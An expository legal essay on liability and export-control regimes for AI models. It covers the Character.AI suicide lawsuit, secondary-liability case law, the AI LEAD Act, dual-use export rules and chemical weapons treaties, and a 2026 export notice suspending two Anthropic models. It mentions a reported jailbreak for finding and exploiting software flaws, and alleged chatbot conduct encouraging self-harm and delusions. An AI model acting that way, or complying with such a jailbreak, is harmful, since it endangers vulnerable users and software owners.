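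The comparison with AI depends on how much the supplier earns from risky customers. DuPont could stop supplying implant makers at almost no cost. An AI developer that earns a large share of its revenue from hospitals would be much slower to stop serving them, although it might well refuse to serve a small firm that makes an app for people with eating disorders.

A model also differs from Teflon in what counts as a sound component. Teflon's weakness under pressure was not a defect, because no material suits every purpose. A developer could likewise argue that its model is sound and that only a reckless customer would use it for triage. But, as in Europe, that argument fails if the model makes the same mistake in every product that uses it, such as confidently inventing drug doses.

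### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A Florida lawsuit tested several of these rules on a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, aged fourteen, spent months on the app Character.AI talking to chatbots that imitated fictional characters. He became withdrawn, his schoolwork declined, and in February 2024 he died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

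In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of the claims. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling concerned which claims the law allows, not what had happened.

The companies argued that the app was a service, not a product. American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and judges had rejected claims based on the content of a violent video game and of *Dungeons & Dragons* literature. But a Florida trial court had accepted that Lyft's app was a product in a claim that it had distracted a driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from the app's design, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged design defects included a failure to check users' ages, characters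 that stuttered and appeared to type like real people, and no way to exclude indecent content.

This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because training determines what the model writes. A sentence encouraging self-harm is expression, but a chatbot's tendency to produce such sentences comes from choices about data and training. Conway did not have to choose between these descriptions, because Garcia had complained about enough features of the app other than the chatbot's text.

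The companies also relied on the First Amendment. Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. She thought the companies had drawn analogies with video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together express anything.

The negligence claim faced a different obstacle, because in Florida a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless it has taken custody of him, as a hospital does. But Conway found that someone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, has a duty to take precautions. This duty doesn't depend on knowing the victim, so Character Technologies could owe it to Sewell.

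Google's position was closest to that of a developer whose model ends up in someone else's app. The founders of Character Technologies had built a language model called LaMDA at Google, and they left to start the company after Google declined to release the model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google insisted that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025).

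Conway agreed that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public, which should reassure AI researchers who publish their methods. But Garcia alleged that Google had first built the underlying model and had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. On substantial participation, Conway relied on the specialised computing power that Google Cloud supplied. Garcia alleged that the product would not have existed without it.

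The reasoning on computing power is the weakest part of the ruling. A chip supplier, like an electricity company, is necessary to a chatbot but does not decide how it talks to children. Conway herself cited a case in which the court found that designing car seats together with the carmaker was not substantial participation. The allegation about the model is much stronger. But if other judges follow her on computing power, a developer that hosts a customer's version of its model could lose the protection of the component-parts doctrine without seeing the customer's app.

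The claims never reached a jury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 the defendants told the court they had agreed to settle, and that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the lawsuit. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Other courts may find Conway's ruling on products and components persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

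Later lawsuits raise the question of misuse more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI makes both the model and the app, so the family does not have to show who supplied which part. OpenAI answered that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Under the ordinary rule, that defence works only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and it is not surprising that an unhappy teenager would talk to a chatbot about suicide.

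State governments have since sued as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages. Because a claim about false assurances rests largely on what the company told the public, the states may avoid some of the disputes over whether ChatGPT is a product and whether it caused a particular death.

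### Tools with lawful and unlawful uses

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting is a form of secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's wrong, while product liability holds a company responsible for its own product. The Supreme Court has limited secondary liability in several cases about tools with both lawful and unlawful uses.

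The U.S. Supreme Court case *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984) concerned the Betamax, an early home video recorder. Two film studios sued Sony because some owners used the Betamax to record the studios' programmes without permission. Sony's only contact with buyers was when it sold them the recorder, so the case against it rested on the fact that it should have known some buyers would infringe copyright.

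The justices rejected the claim by five votes to four. They borrowed a rule from patent law, under which the seller of a product is not responsible for buyers' infringements if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch it once later was such a use. The two studios' combined share of television programming was well below 10%, and many other producers did not mind the recording. A ruling against Sony would have let a few copyright owners control a machine that other people wanted.

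Almost any general-purpose model has substantial lawful uses, so this rule favors developers. But the studios failed to prove that home recording had cost them anything, so the case is a weak guide when a tool has contributed to a death.

In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software. The software could be used lawfully, but *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Grokster had taken active steps to encourage infringement. For example, it marketed the software to users of Napster, a similar program that people mostly used to copy music illegally.

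The Supreme Court extended this caution to terrorism in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies because the terrorist group ISIS had used their platforms. A federal statute allowed claims against anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* reported. Aiding and abetting means conscious and culpable participation in a specific wrong. The companies knew that ISIS was among their users but gave it the same service as everyone else, and the justices observed that criminals also use mobile phones and email. In 2025 the Court used similar reasoning to reject Mexico's lawsuit accusing American gunmakers of helping dealers who sold to traffickers.

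In March 2026 the Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had kept many subscribers connected after receiving repeated notices that they were illegally downloading music. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. All nine justices agreed to reverse, and seven joined an opinion holding that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service for that purpose. A claimant can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

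So in copyright law, a supplier is not liable merely because it knows which customer is misusing its service. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as ordinary aiding and abetting. She thought internet providers would now have little reason to act against repeat offenders. The European Commission takes nearly the opposite approach in its guidelines on banned AI practices, expecting a supplier to act once it learns of a particular customer's misuse.

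The debt collector's voice agent shows where the boundary probably lies outside copyright. The model developer knows that some of its thousands of customers will build products that harass people, but that general knowledge does not make it an accomplice to any of them. If it receives a complaint about this software firm and does nothing, it has specific knowledge but has still only provided its ordinary service. Under *Taamneh*, the claimant would then need strong evidence of both help and guilty knowledge. If the developer's engineers then help the firm adjust the agent to keep calling employers who have asked it to stop, they are helping with a particular wrong.

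Conway used the same distinction against Google. A claimant must prove that an accomplice actually knew of the wrong, and carelessness or recklessness in not knowing is not enough. She held that internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support the inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Unlike Twitter's platform, Google's cloud services were available only to sophisticated customers, and Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

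These cases give a developer less protection than they appear to. *Cox* interpreted copyright law, and a developer that is not an accomplice to a user's wrongdoing can still have sold a defective product. A model can also produce the unlawful material itself. In the Betamax case, the justices distinguished an older decision against a film company that had supplied an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur*, because Sony supplied only the video recorder. A developer whose model writes out most of a copyrighted novel is arguably closer to the film company. The Congressional Research Service limits its remark about *Cox* to companies "that do not themselves infringe copyrights".

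### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would settle some of the issues that *Garcia* left open. It would create a federal claim against AI developers and, in fewer situations, deployers. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could all sue.

| Issue | State tort law now | Under the AI LEAD Act |
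|---|---|---|
| Is AI software a product? | Courts decide, sometimes claim by claim | Yes, for every AI system |
| Loss of income or reputation alone | Product liability usually does not cover it | Covered |
| Maker of a sound component | Normally protected | No separate rule |
| Deployer | Depends on the state and the claim | Liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it |
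| Contract terms that waive victims' rights | Sometimes valid | Unenforceable |

Under the bill, a developer would be liable if it designed its system carelessly, gave careless instructions or warnings, broke an express promise about the system, or sold it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The last ground is strict liability, and it would cover systems that are dangerous when people use or misuse them "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The bill does not mention crimes by third parties, so courts would have to decide whether a poisoner's use of a chatbot was foreseeable and whether the crime broke the chain of causation.

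The bill's definition of design includes a system's training data, testing and fine-tuning, and also "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer therefore could not argue that a dangerous ability was outside the design because nobody had planned it. Claimants who allege a defective design would have to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The drafting of this requirement is confusing, because it refers to the clause on careless design but describes the defect in words from the clause on strict liability. A court could apply the requirement to both clauses or only to the one on careless design.

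Disputes over deployers' liability would mostly be about the intended use. A deployer that uses a system as its developer intended has neither modified nor misused it. If the developer specified no intended use, courts would infer one from its target market and how it distributed the product. Few lawful uses of a chatbot sold to the general public for any purpose would be contrary to its intended use, so liability would stay mostly with the developer. A developer could shift some liability to deployers by specifying narrow uses, which would give companies a reason to write restrictive terms that they did not expect customers to follow. Even then, a deployer would be liable on this ground only if its misuse was intentional.

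A deployer that had done nothing wrong could usually have the claim against it dismissed if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay in its place and could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would help victims of systems whose makers have disappeared, as Vitek did. It could also make a small business responsible for defects in a model that it could not test.

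Unlike the statutes that forbid critical harm, the bill sets no minimum scale of damage, and its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". The woman who lost her job over the debt collector's phone call would therefore have a claim if she could prove a defect or carelessness. Her strongest claim would be against the software firm, which counts as the developer of the voice agent and could have added an identity check cheaply. She could also sue the company that trained the model. The bill has no component-parts defence and no exemption for open-weight models, so that company would have to argue that its model was not defective or did not cause the loss.

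The bill would set a minimum standard, and states could give victims stronger protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee emphasises in its summary that the bill prescribes no particular steps for developing an AI system. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, which the National Law Review describes as a potential fairness and due process problem. This rule would be hardest on developers that published open-weight models years ago and cannot recall them. The last action listed on the *AI LEAD Act* page of the bill tracker wtfvote.us is the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it.

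## Export controls and weapons treaties for dual-use goods

A product liability claim begins with an injury, whereas export control tries to keep a product away from the wrong buyer. Officials and sellers therefore have to decide whether to allow a sale before they know how the buyer will use the product. This is hardest for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A corrosion-resistant tank can hold ingredients for a pesticide or a nerve agent, and its manufacturer usually can't tell which the buyer intends to make.

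### Lists and end uses

Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) lists dual-use items, including software and technology, that nobody may export from the Union without an authorisation. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*, the list is based on internationally agreed controls and includes nuclear materials, computers, lasers and navigation equipment. Most entries describe an item by its technical parameters. Chemical reaction vessels, for example, are listed if they have a volume between 100 and 20,000 litres and inner surfaces of glass, titanium or certain other resistant materials, whatever the buyer intends to use them for.

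A seller can apply such an entry without knowing anything about the customer, but a weapons programme can get around it by ordering two 90-litre vessels. Article 4 addresses this with an end-use control, a rule triggered by what the buyer will do with an item or what the seller knows about that use. An unlisted item can need a licence if the buyer intends to use it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can carry them. The same applies to some military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and to parts for illegally exported military goods. Article 5 extends this to unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression.

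The American Export Administration Regulations have the same two parts. The Commerce Control List corresponds to Annex I, and Part 744 contains the end-use controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations. Its overview of Part 744 includes nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes, military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and some semiconductor manufacturing. The weapons controls apply to every item subject to the regulations, so even an ordinary pump needs a licence if the exporter knows it will go to a nerve agent plant.

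An end-use control is a use-based prohibition. A list of controlled items works more like the size trigger in SB 1047, because it applies whatever the buyer intends, even to a shampoo maker. BIS can fine a company that exports a listed item without a licence even if the company misread the specification in good faith, while the end-use controls on weapons apply only if the company knew of the weapons use or had received a notice.

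### What the seller has to know

Suppose a foreign trading firm orders forty 90-litre vessels from an American manufacturer. Under section 744.4 of the US Export Administration Regulations, the manufacturer needs a licence to export them if it knows that anyone, anywhere, will use them to make chemical or biological weapons.

Exporters rarely have actual knowledge of a weapons use, because buyers for weapons programmes seldom disclose it. But BIS notes that knowledge "encompasses more than positive knowledge" and includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. If an engineer emails the sales director that the buyer's drawings look like a nerve agent plant, deliberately leaving the email unopened does not protect the company.

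Usually the company has only hints of what a customer plans to do. A supplement to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists warning signs, or "red flags". The best-known is an order for sophisticated computers from a small bakery. Others are a buyer who doesn't understand the product but wants it anyway, one who declines routine installation and training, and one who gives a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. If the company sees no red flags, it may take the customer's word and has no general duty to investigate. If it sees one, it has to find an innocent explanation, hold back the shipment or apply for a licence. The guidance also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff not to discuss customers' plans, because a policy of avoiding bad news usually makes the penalty worse.

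Finally, if the government sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a weapons programme, it can notify the company that a licence is required. If the goods are already at sea when the notice arrives, BIS forbids the company to go any further with the sale until it has a licence. A company that knows the goods are destined for a weapons programme needs a licence even if it receives no notice.

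Article 4 of the European regulation uses the same ingredients but leaves more of the decision to the state:

| What the seller knows about an unlisted item | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and there are no warning signs | No licence | No licence |
| It has grounds for suspicion | No licence, unless a member state's own law requires one | It must resolve the suspicion, hold the shipment or apply for a licence |
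| It is aware that the buyer intends a weapons use | It must notify the authority, which decides whether it needs a licence | It needs a licence, and awareness of a high probability is enough |
| The government has sent it a notice | It needs a licence | It needs a licence |

Article 4 also allows the authority to intervene if the items "are or may be" intended for a weapons programme, whereas the seller must notify the authority only when it is aware that they are.

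This is a sensible way to divide responsibility because the seller has only an order form and perhaps a website to go on, while the government may have intercepted messages and records of the buyer's orders from other suppliers. Each order can look innocent even if together they would equip a factory. A notice gives the seller the government's conclusion without the secret evidence, and the seller can no longer plead ignorance. But if the government misses the pattern and the seller has seen no warning signs, the vessels go to the weapons plant and the seller has broken no end-use control.

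A seller who knows that a buyer will use goods to make weapons can face a much heavier penalty than a fine. In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in textile dyeing and in making mustard gas. Saddam Hussein's forces used mustard gas against Iranians and Kurds. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he had known that the chemical was meant for making the gas. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of any genocidal aim.

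### Weapons defined by purpose

Both tools of export law depend on a list, either of items or of end uses. The chemical and biological weapons treaties use a broader rule, the general-purpose criterion, which defines a weapon by the purpose for which someone holds a substance, whether or not the substance is listed.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not name any germs. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a state would find it hard to justify growing a tonne of it for peaceful purposes.

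Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic law enforcement. The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. According to the annex that contains them, the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

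Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, factories use it to make plastics, and the chemical industry produces tens of millions of tonnes a year. German troops also released it at Ypres in April 1915, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. Under Article II, whether chlorine counts as a chemical weapon depends on what its holder intends to do with it.

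1. A town's waterworks keeps ten one-tonne cylinders. The purpose is peaceful and the quantity fits it, so the cylinders are not weapons. If a valve breaks and the gas kills a neighbour, the waterworks may have been negligent, but it has not used a chemical weapon.
2. An army officer takes two of the cylinders to drop on a rebel town. They are now chemical weapons, even if bad weather grounds the helicopter and he never uses them.
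3. When inspectors find the cylinders, the officer says that they are for purifying water at his barracks. The inspectors can check this against the quantity. At a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, a barracks that uses 20,000 litres of water a day needs about 15 kilograms of chlorine a year, so a single cylinder would last for more than sixty years.

Something close to the second case happened at Douma in Syria. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings there in April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria had joined the convention in 2013, and chlorine's absence from the convention's schedules would not have been a defence.

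The criterion also covers unlisted substances, so a chemist can't avoid the ban by inventing a new nerve agent, as the inventor of a new intoxicant might avoid drug laws. When someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in 2018, the treaty's schedules did not include these agents. The treaty's members added them the following year, but a Novichok made for poisoning people was already a chemical weapon under the treaty.

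The criterion's weakness is that purpose is hard to prove. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, much of it in supposedly civilian institutes. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The convention has no inspectors who could have checked what the institutes were doing.

A definition based on purpose can also cover too much. Congress copied the chemical treaty's definition into a criminal statute, and federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, letterbox and door of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant to treat a local assault like chemical warfare.

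For general-purpose AI, this criterion would spare legislators from having to predict which chemical or chatbot a criminal might use. But it mostly holds the user responsible. Someone who makes a toxic gas with a chatbot's help in order to poison people has a chemical weapon as soon as he has the gas, while a developer that has never heard of him has neither the gas nor the intention. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids states to assist anyone in making such weapons, and the American statute extends this ban to people and companies, but only if they act knowingly. A developer's liability for assistance under that statute would therefore depend on what it knew.

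### The attempt to list model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to put AI models on the control list. Its rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for model weights (a model's trained parameters). According to the law firm King & Spalding, the entry left out open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It covered the weights of models that companies trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

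The threshold was the same as in SB 1047. Like the 100-litre threshold for reaction vessels, it could be applied without knowing anything about a company's customers, because the company only had to count training operations. But it is a much worse measure of danger, because fine-tuning can make a model more capable after release, whereas a vessel's volume is fixed.

The rule exempted open-weight models, although anyone can download a published model, including the military intelligence services that the rule was meant to keep from obtaining closed ones. BIS judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time, and American export regulations also generally exclude published technology and software. A company therefore needed a licence to send its weights privately to a laboratory in a restricted country, but not to publish them.

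Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, cloud companies were also to treat it as a red flag if certain foreign-owned customers wanted computing services to help train a model above the threshold.

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO, Congress's audit office, later examined the press release in its decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

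The same day, BIS issued guidance that relied on end-use controls instead. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* explains that supplying chips for AI training could need a licence if the supplier had "knowledge" that the model would serve a weapons programme or military intelligence in China and certain other countries. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* includes a scenario in which a company sells chips to a data centre knowing that the centre will use them to train models for a company based in China. The guidance covered American citizens who provide services as well as companies that sell chips. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* says the guidance advised suppliers to get assurances from end users and specifically mentioned cloud companies outside the United States.

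Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that the guidance itself gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger licence requirements. That seems too strong, because a general warning that Chinese companies may train models for the military gives a supplier no information about a particular customer. But a supplier that has read the warning will find it harder to explain why it ignored a red flag.

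The guidance covered the chips and services that go into a model but not the finished model, and a foreign customer could still use an American chatbot without anyone needing a licence.

### A notice about two models

For eighteen days in June 2026, US export controls restricted access to two Anthropic models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, the usual name for a notice under Part 744. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans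 that quickly, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that would let people use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter itself relied partly on the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement regardless of end use.

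Notices of this kind normally concern particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to tell American chip companies that they need a licence to supply specific customers. Unlike those notices, one that covers every foreigner gives the seller no new information about who is dangerous. In effect, it adds the product to the control list, but without published criteria and for one company only.

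Four members of the House, two from each party, raised this problem in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and remained unrestricted, and how developers could tell whether their own models might be restricted next.

A second letter on 26 June exempted a list of approved organisations from the requirement on Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without an order.

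The episode left open whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user receives answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the customer receives no code or controlled technology, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress in June, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

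The letter also relied on the deemed export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that, by this reasoning, an export can happen while both the model and the user are in the United States. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the letter in court, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

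### The position in late 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS removed the 2025 rule from the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091, which covered model weights, was also removed. The control list therefore no longer has an entry specifically for AI models.

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), again focuses on chips. Its central provision, section 744.24, is an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. This also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Online shops and social media companies can still use such data centres to run their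 recommendation systems.

"Significant" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. The limit covers groups of linked data centres as well as single sites, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several buildings.

The rule also covers changes of use. A data centre in a third country might buy its chips to serve local customers and later start selling computing power to a Chinese company. Its operator would then need a licence, even though the original seller did nothing wrong and may never learn of the change. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule was published have 90 days to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

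The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the old opinions on remote access but does not entirely overturn them. The rule restricts Chinese companies that rent foreign computers to train or run their own models. It does not settle whether an American developer exports its model when someone abroad types a question into it, so another letter like Anthropic's remains possible.

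### Applying the rules to a model developer

The knowledge test carries over fairly well to a developer that sells businesses access to its model through its own servers, because the developer knows who is paying and can often see what the customer does. An account registered to a bakery but used mainly for missile guidance work would be as clear a warning sign as the bakery's order for computers.

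The European Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices give suppliers some reason not to check their own platforms. The American approach to export controls addresses this problem by warning companies against self-blinding, so a deliberate policy of not looking counts against them. However, this covers only companies that avoid facts on purpose. A developer that deletes conversations quickly because its customers want privacy is probably not self-blinding, and it has no duty to search unless there is a warning sign.

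Notices that name a customer work even better for a hosted model than for goods. If American intelligence learns that a software firm in Dubai is buying for a missile programme, BIS can tell the developer, and the developer can close the account the same day. A chemical company cannot stop a customer from using a vessel that is already installed.

A notice sent after an open-weight model is released comes too late to stop the weights from spreading. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Inspectors may be able to find a misdirected vessel, but anyone can copy published weights at almost no cost, and no one knows how many copies exist. The state would have to act before publication or control something that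 remains scarce, as the November rule does with chips.

Requiring a licence to publish model weights might also conflict with free speech, an objection that sellers of reaction vessels cannot raise. According to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution, and any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they do.

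Remote access raises a different problem, because the same service can be harmless or dangerous depending on the model's answer. If a model gave a foreign user unpublished instructions for making an item on the control list, the answer itself might be an export of controlled technology, whether or not the model was controlled. The developer would not have decided to send those instructions and might not know they had been sent. Export law, however, assumes that sellers know what they are shipping, even when they don't know why the customer wants it.

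The lack of identified customers is probably the biggest obstacle. A vessel maker may have a few hundred customers, each with an address and a line of business that somebody can check. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a chatbot developer has little more than an email address for most users. An end-use control requires knowledge about a particular transaction, so a developer that knows only that some users will want help with a weapon would usually need no licence for any of them. Under New York's original release ban, by contrast, a court might have considered all the users together.

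A developer could make the knowledge test work by identifying its customers before giving them the most dangerous functions. Limiting Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 to approved organisations had roughly this effect. This approach is practical for a security tool that a few hundred companies need, but a developer of a general-purpose model would have to turn away almost everybody to exclude a few.

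## How the AI Act came to regulate the model as well as its uses

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, set a system's obligations largely by what the seller stated about it, unlike export rules, which depend on what a seller knows about its buyer. Apart from the bans in Article 5, the heaviest duties applied to "high-risk" systems, and a system's intended purpose determined whether it was high-risk. Software for ranking job applicants would have been high-risk, but the same software sold for ranking films would not. The Commission estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), it did so partly to answer critics who thought it was overregulating a young market.

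A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in the Act's sense, because its developer sells it for almost any use. For this reason, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) finds such models hard to place in any of the Act's risk categories. Under the 2021 draft, a start-up that built a hiring tool on a language model would have had to meet every requirement for a high-risk system, including data documentation and accuracy testing. The company that had trained the model, and knew about its data and accuracy, would have had almost no obligations. Under a recital, suppliers of pre-trained models were merely expected to cooperate "as appropriate".

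According to Kutterer, the Commission expected the firm selling the high-risk system to get the information from its suppliers, and mostly had in mind narrow models trained for one task, such as classifying images. That was reasonable when the supplier was a contractor who wanted the work, but a start-up is much less likely to get training records from a company with thousands of other customers.

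### The rival answers

In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, proposed excluding general-purpose systems from the Act. In 2022, the French presidency proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use for high-risk purposes. The governments adopted a version of the French proposal on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

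The governments' reason was fairness along the supply chain, since a start-up with a hiring tool could not meet the requirements without the developer's help. But they disagreed about how much to ask of developers, so they left the details to a later act of the Commission. Their text would also have exempted any developer that excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided that it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Kutterer concludes that developers could have avoided regulation through their usage policies. These conditions might have prevented some of this, because the developer of a popular chatbot has reason to expect that some employers will use it to rank applicants. Applied strictly, though, they would have invalidated almost every exclusion.

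The European Parliament had more time to react to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it proposed Article 28b, which covered general-purpose models, which it called "foundation models", even before anyone built them into a product. Developers would have had to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. They would also have had to involve independent experts in reducing these risks and document those that remained. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, said the aim was to cover the whole value chain. Gstrein and colleagues give the example of language bias, which a developer can address early, whatever the final application.

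Parliament's list, like Learned Hand's formula, was difficult to apply because a developer would have to consider every product that anyone might build with its model. Parliament also put the article among the rules for high-risk uses, which Kutterer says led to inconsistencies.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications and not in the technology itself, so the Act should regulate applications. For models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what their models could and could not do. There would be no fines at first, though the Union could add them later if companies broke the codes. The three governments also opposed untested rules. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped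 to compete with American companies.

Spain, which held the Council's presidency, circulated a compromise on 28 November. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) set limited duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with "systemic risk". It described the most advanced models as risky because their outputs "may not be known and understood" when the developer releases them. The 2021 draft had in effect excused developers that did not know how people would use their models, whereas the Spanish compromise treated that ignorance as a reason to give them duties.

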